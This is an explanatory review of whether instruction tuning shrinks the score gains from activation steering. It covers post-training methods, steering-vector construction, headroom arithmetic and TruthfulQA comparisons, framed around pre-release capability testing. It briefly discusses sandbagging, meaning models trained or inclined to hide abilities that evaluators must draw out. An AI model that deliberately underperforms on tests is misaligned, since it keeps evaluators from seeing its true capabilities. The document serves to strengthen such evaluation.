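# Does instruction tuning leave less room for activation steering to raise capability?

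## Post-training, activation steering and elicitation

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering the numbers that pass between its layers while it runs, without retraining. On some tests, a model scores higher with steering than without it. The question is whether tuning a model to follow instructions reduces the gain available from steering.

This question matters to people who test models before release. Developers increasingly base their safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough to deploy) on tests the model fails, such as dangerous tasks it does not complete. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) points out that a test that varies only the prompt gives a lower bound on capability, because a better method might have drawn out more. An evaluator who has the model's weights (the numbers set by training)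 can also edit its internals to see whether it then succeeds. This takes time and skill, and the model awaiting release is nearly always a tuned one, so the evaluator wants to know whether steering a tuned model is likely to reveal capabilities that prompting missed.

### From base model to tuned model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers train it on trillions of tokens of text to predict the next token. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given an exam question, it may write the answer or more exam questions, since both are plausible continuations. Post-training is all the training after pretraining.

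Instruction tuning, which engineers mostly call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually comes first in post-training. Developers collect instructions paired with good responses and adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Instruction tuning raises the logarithm of that product, averaged over the collection. This objective doesn't measure whether a response is true, so the people who choose the examples have to judge that beforehand. A tuned model is one that has had instruction tuning, whatever further training follows.

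Preference training uses comparisons between responses. The older method, described in *Value Drifts* (2025), first fits a reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses people will prefer. It then trains the language model to earn high reward, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. Each training item contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one (*WildTrace*, 2026), and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both methods train the model to produce responses that judges prefer, so they favour correct responses only as far as the judges can identify them.

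Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the judge with a program. The model attempts a problem, and the program checks whether the final number matches or the code passes its tests. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) formulates this training as maximising the expected reward. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Developers rely heavily on this kind of training to make reasoning models, which write long step-by-step reasoning before they answer.

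Distillation is supervised training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its simplest form, it has the same objective as instruction tuning and differs only in the source of the responses. Zhao and colleagues divide post-training by the source of the text. Supplied text, including a teacher's, can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet reliably produce, whereas training on a model's own attempts improves it in situations it already reaches. They don't treat this division as strict, because reinforcement learning with strong enough guidance can also help a model reach lines of reasoning that are otherwise hard to reach.

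Real post-training recipes combine these methods. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with the data and checkpoints from every stage made public. The team built a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, from a base model using supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Olmo 3 Instruct, built from the same base, went through the same kinds of stage but answers directly, without long reasoning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that the smaller Instruct model starts from a Think checkpoint. It then trains on about 2.2 million examples, drawn partly from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so its training includes distillation as well as the plain instruction tuning that readers would expect from its name.

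A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. It has had post-training but no instruction tuning, so it does not count as a tuned model here. Late in base training, Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed in instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare for post-training. The label "base" therefore identifies only a model's stage of training, and the model may already have been trained on instructions followed by good answers.

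### The residual stream and the steering step

Most of today's large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how information passes between the layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector (a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers) called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, which represents the token. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The stream does no computation of its own, so at any depth it is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

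A model's activations are the values it computes internally on a particular input. Unlike its weights, they change from one input to the next.

Since the layers communicate by adding, an experimenter can intervene by adding. The basic steering step is

h becomes h + αv

where h is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. The later layers then process the changed vector as they would any other. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, set this beside two more familiar ways of adapting a model: fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes what happens in between. It is also easy to undo. With α at zero the original model is back.

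The usual reason to expect that adding one fixed vector will have a sensible effect is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in the space of activations. Ostermann and colleagues rely on a weaker claim, that roughly linear structure is common and stable enough for an added vector to have predictable effects, even if the hypothesis doesn't hold for every concept and every layer.

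Researchers find the best layer and strength by experiment because theory doesn't predict them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tried every layer with the strength, α, set to 1 and −1, and looked for the largest effect on held-out questions. A negative α steers the model away from the behaviour. They limited the range of α because large values degrade the text. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, instead shift the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, before those outputs reach the residual stream.

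### Where the vector comes from

The most common way to compute a steering vector is to take a difference of means. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) pair each request with a copy that has one extra instruction, such as to use a certain output format. They record the residual stream at the last token of both. In an invented example, the stream has only two numbers and the extra instruction is "work step by step".

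| Question | With the instruction | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (5, 4) | (3, 1) | (2, 3) |
| Mean | (4, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

The steering vector v is (2, 1). The first number rises by 2 every time, so it looks tied to the instruction. The change in the second number varies from question to question. Averaging reduces this variation, but with three pairs, some of the remaining 1 could well be noise. Panickssery and colleagues use hundreds of pairs for this reason.

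If a new question comes without the instruction and the stream at the chosen layer is (1, 3), steering with α = 1 changes it to (3, 4), α = 0.5 to (2, 3.5), and α = −1 to (−1, 2). For format instructions, Stolfo and colleagues choose α separately for each input, adding just enough of the vector to bring the activation as far along the direction as the average "with" example. In this example, α is 1 for (1, 3) but only 0.2 for (3, 3), which is already almost as far along the direction as that average.

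A vector computed like this, from contrasting examples and without optimisation against a score, is an extracted vector. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that the mean difference is the single shift that brings the "without" activations closest to their "with" partners, in average squared distance. In the table, adding (2, 1) to each "without" point leaves squared errors of 0, 4 and 4, and any other fixed shift leaves a larger total. The mean difference is calculated only from activations, so it doesn't take into account whether the model goes on to answer correctly.

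In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) add one trainable vector at the end of every layer and freeze all the original weights. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and each earns a reward if its boxed answer is correct. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses the same set-up and describes how the vectors are updated. They start at zero, and training shifts them to make the better solutions more probable, weighting each solution by how far its reward is above or below the average for that problem. A model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers would have about 131,000 trainable numbers and billions of frozen ones.

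Vectors can also be trained on other objectives. The method in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) trains a vector on pairs of preferred and unwanted responses, because its developers found that extracted vectors did not always match the behaviour they wanted. Training a vector takes more computation than extracting one, since it needs repeated rounds of optimisation rather than only ordinary runs of the model, and it usually requires labelled data. The repeated optimisation makes it similar to fine-tuning with very few parameters.

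### Scores, abilities and elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability that it has but does not display by default. Steering is one way to do this, along with better prompts, worked examples, tools, repeated attempts and light fine-tuning. The idea makes sense only if a model's score can differ from its ability, and the score can be too high or too low. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) takes this point from cognitive science and gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating, without knowing the material, and one who knows it but fails because of anxiety.

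Suppose a test question is how many protons a water molecule contains, and the answer must be a number in a box. The correct answer is ten, eight from the oxygen and one from each hydrogen. A model can score zero in several ways. It may have no information about how many protons oxygen has, in which case there is nothing to elicit. It may write "ten protons" and run on into another question, so the grading program finds no box. Or it may answer immediately and get it wrong, even though it has both proton counts and adds them correctly when a prompt leads it through the sum.

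Missing formats are a particular problem with base models, which have had little or no practice at answering in the way a test requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one remedy, which is to compare the probabilities the model gives to alternative completions instead of having it write an answer. Ettinger and colleagues warn that correcting a prompt template can account for more of an improvement than the reinforcement learning credited with it. The same caution applies to a trained vector whose reward depends on a boxed answer, since part of that reward can come from getting the model to box its answers.

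To look for skills that a model has but fails to use, Li and colleagues train a probe, a simple classifier, to sort true answers from false ones using only the model's activations. They then compare the probe's accuracy ("knowing") with the accuracy of the model's written answers ("telling"). If the probe is more accurate, the activations hold information that the written answers do not reflect.

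Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They treat the model as the function defined by its weights and architecture, and the prompt and sampling method as background conditions that an evaluator may vary. Steering is hard to place in this scheme because it leaves the weights unchanged but alters the activations inside the function.

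The other attempt is statistical. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates accuracy, the chance p of a right answer in one attempt, from capability, which is whether the model can realistically generate a right answer. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time therefore scores badly on a single attempt but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty. The measure needs questions that are hard to guess, because ten blind guesses on a four-option question have a 94% chance of including at least one right answer.

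*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what models can do, uses "elicitation gap" for the difference between a model's score on a plain test and its score when well elicited. A model's headroom is the difference between its ordinary score and the best score it could reach with the same weights. Researchers can't measure that best score directly, except roughly in the artificial case where they have trained a model to hide an ability they had already measured.

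A higher score after an intervention also does not show whether the model already had the ability. *Bits That Count* addresses this by estimating how much generalisable information a model absorbs in training. If a tiny amount unlocks most of the performance, the training probably elicited an existing ability, and if it takes a great deal, the training probably taught a new one. Sinii and colleagues instead work from the assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already contains, so they read a gain from steering as evidence of an existing skill. This assumption is plausible when steering adds only a handful of numbers, but less so when a vector is trained at every layer on thousands of problems with known answers.

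## The argument that post-training leaves less to gain

The argument for expecting little from steering a tuned model has three premises:

1. Post-training mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has.
2. Steering can only amplify what is already in the network.
3. Post-training and steering draw on the same stock of unused ability.

If all three premises hold, a tuned model has already used part of the stock, and steering should raise its score less than the base model's. One could accept premises 1 and 2 but reject premise 3. For example, a student might lose marks for illegible handwriting and for unchecked sums. Both faults hide knowledge the student has, but fixing the handwriting would leave the sums unchecked.

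### What the gain depends on

Call the model's ordinary score P and the best score that elicitation could reach with the same weights C. The headroom is then C − P. A given steering method captures some share r of the headroom, which is the model's responsiveness to that method. The gain from steering is

G = r(C − P)

This is true by definition, so it can't settle the question, but it separates three quantities that post-training might change. The argument involves only one of them, P. Post-training raises P, which shrinks the headroom. If C and r stay the same, the gain falls by r times the rise in P.

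Suppose a base model has P = 20, C = 60 and r = 0.5, so steering adds 20 points. Post-training then raises P to 50. If C and r stay the same, steering adds only 5 points, which fits the argument. But if post-training also raises C to 80 and r to 0.9, steering adds 27 points, more than it added to the base model.

In this example, neither change would be enough alone. With C at 80 and r still at 0.5, the gain is 15. With r at 0.9 and C still at 60, it is 9, and even perfect responsiveness would give only 10, because only 10 points remain. The argument can therefore still hold after a moderate change in C or r, and how large that change can be depends on how far P has risen.

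Experimenters can measure P and G but not C. A tuned model that gains 5 points from steering might have had only 5 points of headroom, or it might have had 50, of which the vector captured a tenth. The experiment gives the same result in both cases, but only the first would reassure a safety evaluator.

### Three ways to compare gains

A larger gain can mean more points gained, a larger share of the remaining error removed, or a higher final score with steering. The share of remaining error removed is the points gained divided by the points the model was short of a perfect score without steering. The table applies all three measures to the invented models.

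| Model | P | C | r | Points gained | Share of remaining error removed | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20 | 60 | 0.5 | 20 | 25% | 40 |
| Tuned, only P higher | 50 | 60 | 0.5 | 5 | 10% | 55 |
| Tuned, P and C higher | 50 | 80 | 0.5 | 15 | 30% | 65 |
| Tuned, all three higher | 50 | 80 | 0.9 | 27 | 54% | 77 |

Steering raises the base model's score by 20 points and that of the tuned model with higher P and C by 15. However, it removes a larger share of the tuned model's errors (30% against 25%), and the tuned model ends with the higher score. Where tuning has raised only P, the base model gains more points and loses a larger share of its errors, but the tuned model still ends with the higher score.

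The argument is about how many points steering adds to a model's score. This measure is biased against models that already score high, since a model that starts at 95 can't gain more than 5 points however well steering works. Measuring the share of remaining errors that steering fixes corrects for this, but it assumes every error is equally easy to fix, when the last few may be on the hardest questions or on questions with a wrong answer key. The final score after steering is the least useful measure for judging whether post-training left less to gain, but it is the one an evaluator most needs, because it shows what the model can do once someone steers it.

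### Does post-training mostly draw out existing ability?

An early version of premise 1 is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 with LIMA, a version of Meta's LLaMA model that they had tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) quotes their claim that "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training". On this view, alignment only selects the style in which the model answers people. The main result, according to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), was that LIMA's responses were equivalent to GPT-4's or strictly preferred in 43% of cases. Later in 2023, Lin and colleagues supported the same view with URIAL, a method that skips tuning and puts a few fixed examples in the base model's prompt.

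LIMA's comparison measured which responses people liked, and people can like a wrong answer. The result is weaker on tests with checkable answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that a handful of examples was enough to give a model the right style, but its scores on mathematics and on questions that combine several facts kept rising with many more examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave a base model only the surface-level part of what alignment training had added. This was enough for safety and for reducing toxic output, but the base model still trailed the aligned one on grade-school mathematics and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

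These gaps don't prove that post-training added something new, since a weak existing skill might also need a lot of practice before it shows in a score. The hypothesis also leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, as *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* points out, so its supporters and critics have been testing different claims.

The more recent dispute is about reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It can be tested more precisely, by comparing the base and trained models over many attempts at each problem. A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so training that raises the rate to 60% has only made the model more reliable at something it could already do. If the trained model solves a problem that the base model never does, training may have added an ability.

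Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test across several model families. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The team concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but lose some of the rarer ones. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, beat its base at every number of attempts.

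A model with hundreds of attempts may simply guess the right final number. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used another model to grade the reasoning, and counted a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By that standard, a reinforcement-trained 32-billion-parameter model led its base at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The hand check covers few problems and the automatic one relies on a fallible grader, so it remains unclear how much of the base models' improvement at high numbers of attempts comes from guessing.

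Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that scores over many attempts fall, but attribute this to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Training typically samples about eight attempts per problem. One success in eight suggests a success rate near 12%, which already makes success within 256 attempts almost certain. Further training on that problem can't improve the many-attempts score, but it concentrates the model on a few favoured solutions. In their runs, between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, the average score on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts.

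The total also combines gains and losses. Some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number stopped being solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the 256-attempt score rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. This is decent evidence that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves. It isn't conclusive, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average would still fail all 256 about 60% of the time.

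Results also depend on what happened before reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning raised the score over 32 attempts considerably, and that reinforcement learning afterwards lowered it slightly. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the same pretraining checkpoint raised the score. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the usual algorithm learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. They added a teacher's worked solutions to only about 20 such borderline problems in each of three rounds, then continued with reinforcement learning. Scores over 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered them by 0.5.

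Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, show that supervised data can affect how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning. They taught a small model an artificial kind of arithmetic in which problems can be solved forward from the start or backward from the result. One version was trained only on forward solutions, one only on backward solutions, and one on a mixture. All three scored about 80% on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the mixed version reached at least 95%, while the forward and backward versions levelled off at about 60% and 50%. The mixed version had been picking a method at random, and reinforcement learning taught it which method suited which problem. The researchers saw no new methods appear. Their result supports premise 1 for reinforcement learning, but it also shows that supervised training can leave two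 models with the same score and very different room to improve.

Even when reinforcement learning draws on ability the base model already has, it does more than make that model's most probable answers more common. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to competition mathematics problems, and substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Sampling that favoured the base model's own most probable solutions recovered none of it, while forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. So the base model could write nearly all of a good solution, but it needed a few tokens that it would rarely have produced itself.

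Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no single answer because the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. If the model occasionally produces full solutions, training amplifies them. If it has every component skill but never combines them, training can teach the combination once the model succeeds by chance. If it lacks a component skill, some other training has to supply it. This account fits the evidence better than either general claim. Premise 1 describes much reinforcement learning on a base model fairly well, but not distillation. Developers usually combine both methods with supervised fine-tuning, so it's unsafe to assume that C is unchanged in a typical tuned model.

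Premise 1 also doesn't imply that little is left to gain. Yue and colleagues treated the base model's score over 256 attempts as an upper bound and compared it with the trained models' score on one attempt. The gap stayed above 40 points across six reinforcement learning algorithms. This overstates what steering could gain, because the base model needs only one right answer in 256 attempts, while a steered model has to be right the first time. Still, on the evidence that most favours premise 1, training was far from drawing out all the capability the base model already had.

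### Can a vector only amplify?

Sinii and colleagues assumed premise 2 when they interpreted their results, so those results can't be evidence for it. Their trained vectors nearly matched full training, but unless we assume premise 2, the vectors might have added some of the skill themselves.

The mechanics of steering give a reason to doubt this argument. Adding a constant does very little in a purely linear system, but the later layers of a transformer are not linear. For example, a unit that outputs x − 3 when x is above 3, and zero otherwise, gives zero for both x = 1 and x = 2. If steering adds 3 to x, the outputs become 1 and 2, so two inputs that gave the same output now give different ones. A vector that does this to many units at once can change what the network computes.

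Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, studied networks with one hidden layer. They set the weights at random, froze them and trained only the biases, which are constants added to each unit's input. They proved that, if the layer is wide enough, the right biases can almost always bring the network as close as desired to any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. This works because a huge random layer will contain, by chance, a small group of units that computes nearly the right function, and the biases can switch off the rest. In an experiment, one random network with 32,000 hidden units learned seven image-recognition tasks, with a different set of biases for each, and did about as well as a fully trained network on most of them.

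The proof requires enormous layers and doesn't directly apply to transformers, but it does expose a weakness in the wording of premise 2. If we say that the biases merely selected something already in the random network, then a random network already contains every skill, and the claim that "steering only amplifies what is present" rules nothing out.

In October 2026, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested this directly on a language model in *Beyond Owls*. They built a small random neural network that turned four numbers into four others, a function that could not have been in any pretraining text. They then trained one steering vector, at one layer of a 35-billion-parameter model, to make the model predict the network's outputs. On new inputs from the training range, the steered model explained 39% of the variation in the outputs. A simple linear formula explained 27%, so the vector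 had captured more than a linear trend. On inputs outside the training range, the steered model explained 11%, less than the formula. Fine-tuning on 50,000 examples reached 92% on inputs from the training range.

The same team also trained a vector for counting letters, which the model did badly without steering, and again the gain was useful but narrow. Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 48.8%, but the steered model got every answer wrong when the true count was outside the range used in training.

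Other experiments show that a vector can carry outside information into a model. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) trained single input vectors from which a frozen model could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens almost perfectly. This is less surprising given that a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers holds 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,900 tokens. Each of those vectors encodes one passage, whereas a steering vector has to help on many different questions. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) trained vectors that made a frozen model reproduce chosen sentences. They worked better for text from books than for shuffled text of the same kind, and worst for gibberish, so the vectors stored content and also relied on what the model had learned about language.

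Premise 2 is therefore an assumption, and it is false as a strict rule for trained vectors. It is much safer for extracted vectors, which are not optimised towards right answers and so have little opportunity to add a new skill. When a trained vector produces a large gain on a familiar kind of problem, the gain is probably mostly amplification, because the one clean test of a new function gave a modest result. That inference becomes weaker as the training uses more labelled examples and the test gets narrower.

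### How the argument can fail

The argument can go wrong in four ways.

- **Post-training adds ability.** C rises along with P, so the headroom may stay the same or grow. Distillation is the likeliest cause. When Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models by steering their bases, they recovered about 76% of the gap for reinforcement-trained models and 11% for distilled ones.

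- **Post-training makes the model more responsive.** Here r rises. A vector that pushes a model towards careful reasoning helps only if the model can then carry the reasoning through to an answer. A tuned model has practised this. A base model given the same push might produce a page of careful-sounding text and never answer the question.

- **Post-training and steering fix different faults.** Suppose a base model scores 20 and could reach 60, with 30 of the missing points lost to bad formatting and 10 to careless reasoning. A vector that fixes only careless reasoning adds 10 points. Post-training then fixes the formatting and raises the score to 50, and the same vector still adds 10. In the formula, r has gone from 0.25 to 1, although nothing about the model's reaction to the vector has changed. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives some support for this possibility. It shows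 that fine-tuning and steering can express different functions, and that training both together beats the best that either reaches alone. The steering in its proof is more flexible than adding one fixed vector, so the result may not carry over in full.

- **Post-training suppresses an ability.** P falls on the affected questions while C stays where it was. If a base model scores 40 and could reach 60, steering with r = 0.5 adds 10 points. If training pushes the score down to 10 and leaves the ability in the weights, the same steering adds 25. Ordinary training may do some of this by accident. In one of the runs that Chen and colleagues report, reinforcement learning cut the share of olympiad problems solved within 256 attempts from 78.5% to 68.7%. Those lost solutions may still be in the weights, where steering could bring them back, or training may have erased them. Sampling more answers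 can't easily tell the two apart, because either way the correct ones have become very rare.

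## Truthfulness and knowledge tests on base and tuned models

The earliest paired comparison goes against the argument that instruction tuning leaves less room for steering to raise capability. In 2023, Li and colleagues steered a base model and two tuned versions of it on the same questions, and the tuned versions gained more. Later tests on other models are mixed, and it is doubtful how much these questions measure knowledge.

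### How Inference-Time Intervention works

The method steers individual attention heads. LLaMA-7B, a base model that Meta released in 2023, has 1,024 of them. The team joined each test question to its true and false reference answers, ran every pair through the model and recorded each head's output at the last token. The rest takes four steps:

1. For each head, train a probe to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's output.
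2. Rank the heads by their probes' accuracy on pairs held back from training, and keep the best few dozen (usually 48).
3. For each chosen head, compute a truthful direction. The version that worked best was the mean output on true answers minus the mean output on false ones, which makes it an extracted vector.
4. While the model writes its answer, shift each chosen head's output along its direction at every token.

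The shift in the last step is

x becomes x + ασθ

where x is the head's output, θ is the truthful direction with its length set to 1, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α is a strength shared by all the heads. If α is 15, a head whose outputs typically vary by 0.2 moves by 3, and one whose outputs vary by 0.4 moves by 6. Without σ, the same shift could be a nudge for one head and a huge jump for another.

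The test was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions in 38 categories. People often get these questions wrong because of popular misconceptions. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot (nothing in particular). In *TruthfulQA* (2021), the best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a model could score perfectly on truthfulness without answering anything. The usual score therefore multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones.

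### The 2023 results

Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B alongside Alpaca and Vicuna, two tuned models built from it. They used half of the questions to find the heads and directions, tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. The table gives the combined score for truthful and informative answers.

| Model | Without steering | With steering | Points gained | Share of remaining error removed | Change in output (KL) |
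|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 30.5% | 42.3% | 11.8 | 17% | 0.27 |
| Alpaca (tuned) | 32.5% | 65.1% | 32.6 | 48% | 0.61 |
| Vicuna (tuned) | 51.5% | 74.0% | 22.5 | 46% | 1.41 |

Steering added more points to the tuned models than to the base model, removed a larger share of their errors and left them with higher scores. Alpaca is the stronger evidence because tuning had raised its unsteered score by only 2 points. If nothing else had changed, steering should have added at most 2 points less to Alpaca than to the base model, but it added 21 points more. Either Alpaca had a higher ceiling than LLaMA-7B, or the same method captured more of its headroom. Vicuna started 21 points above the base model and still gained nearly twice as many points from steering.

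The ceiling may be higher because both tuned models were trained partly on text written by OpenAI's models, so their tuning was partly distillation. But Alpaca's ordinary score suggests that it had learned little about avoiding misconceptions.

One reason for caution is that the tuned models' gains came with a bigger disturbance to their normal output. The last column of the table shows KL divergence, which measures how far steering moved a model's next-token probabilities from their usual values. It was more than twice as large for Alpaca as for the base model, and about five times as large for Vicuna.

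The gains were also much smaller in the multiple-choice version of the test than for written answers. In this version, the experimenters compare the probabilities the model assigns to each reference answer. Accuracy rose by about 3 points for LLaMA-7B, the base model, and by 4 for Alpaca and 6 for Vicuna, so the tuned models still gained more.

### Steering after prompting

In the same paper, steering added much less when the prompt already included examples, which is consistent with the argument that earlier elicitation shrinks the gain from steering. Steering fitted on only 5% of the questions raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%, a gain of 13.0 points. Putting example questions with truthful answers in the prompt raised the score to 49.5% without any steering, and steering then added only another 1.9 points.

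The prompted base model and Vicuna started from almost the same score, 49.5% and 51.5%, but steering added only 1.9 points to the base model and 22.5 to Vicuna. The extra data used to steer Vicuna is unlikely to explain the difference, since more data didn't help the unprompted base model. So the starting score alone is a poor guide to what steering can add, and how the model reached that score also matters. The examples in the base model's prompt came from the same benchmark as the steering directions, and both pushed the model to be more wary of trick questions. General instruction data like Vicuna's probably contains far fewer examples of this kind, which would leave steering to correct the model's tendency to fall for such questions.

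*Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) reports a milder form of the same overlap between prompting and steering. Its method raised LLaMA-7B's combined score by 70% in relative terms without examples in the prompt, and by 18% with them.

### Later paired tests

Adaptive steering differs from the 2023 method in two ways. It groups the training questions into clusters and computes separate directions for each, because a conspiracy theory and a logical fallacy may need different corrections. It also steers more strongly when the probe rates the current activation as less truthful. The tests covered the three models from 2023, plus Llama 2 and the tuned Llama 2-Chat.

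*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) chose heads using small neural networks instead of linear probes, because the networks can pick up more complicated differences between true and false answers. It combined these heads with extracted vectors, and also reported results for LoFiT, an existing method that trains a vector for each chosen head on preferred answers. The main measure was multiple-choice accuracy, the share of questions on which the model gives the best true answer the highest probability.

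| Method and measure | Base → tuned model | Points gained by base | Points gained by tuned | Share of error removed, base | Share of error removed, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive steering, written answers | LLaMA-7B → Alpaca | 19.2 | 9.4 | 25% | 14% |
| Adaptive steering, written answers | LLaMA-7B → Vicuna | 19.2 | 5.8 | 25% | 11% |
| Adaptive steering, written answers | Llama 2 → Llama 2-Chat | 7.0 | 16.9 | 10% | 33% |
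| REAL with extracted vectors, multiple choice | Llama 2 → Llama 2-Chat | 12.4 | 8.5 | 17% | 12% |
| REAL with extracted vectors, multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B → Instruct | 6.1 | 4.2 | 10% | 7% |
| LoFiT (trained vectors), multiple choice | Llama 2 → Llama 2-Chat | 31.3 | 31.0 | 43% | 43% |

The first two rows reverse the 2023 result on the same models, but both the method and the scoring had changed. OpenAI had retired the models that originally judged the answers, and under the replacement LLaMA-7B's unsteered score was 23.1% instead of 30.5%. It's hard to say which change mattered more. Human graders rated 47.9% of the steered base model's answers truthful, compared with 58.0% for the new automatic judge. For steered Llama 2-Chat, the two figures were close, at 71.1% and 73.3%. The base model's large gain under adaptive steering is therefore probably somewhat inflated.

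In the multiple-choice tests with extracted vectors, the base models gained slightly more, but differences in starting score explain little of this. Llama 2-Chat started only 1.6 points above its base, which could account for at most 1.6 points of the roughly 4-point difference in their gains. The two Qwen models started within a point of each other, and their gains differed by just under 2 points. Each steered score varied by a little over 1 point between runs, so some of that difference may be chance. With trained vectors (last row), the gap between Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat disappears. The tuned model seems to have had as much room to improve as its base, but the extracted vector produced less of that improvement. However, LoFiT optimises its vectors on questions from the benchmark, so they may encode patterns that raise scores on this test in particular.

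When Zhan and colleagues applied the original 2023 method to the newer Qwen2.5-7B, multiple-choice accuracy fell by 8.8 points for the base model and 15.7 for the tuned one. They suspect the cause is grouped-query attention, a newer design in which several heads share some of their inputs. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that the method also steers every answer with equal strength, which can spoil answers that were already correct. A tuned model that starts with more correct answers has more that can be spoiled, so a poor result may come from this damage rather than from a lack of room to improve.

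Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, re-implemented the 2023 method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried four strengths. The best one lowered the score by 2 points, or only two of the 100 questions tested. Asking the same model to reason step by step added 12.0 points on 200 questions, and a prompt telling it to act as a fact-checker and weigh common beliefs added 19.1 points on all 817. The fact-checker prompt is tailored to the benchmark, but it changes no weights, so the tuned model had considerable headroom that the steering method failed to reach. Sun thinks nobody can attribute weak steering results to a lack of headroom without matched experiments and a stable way of scoring.

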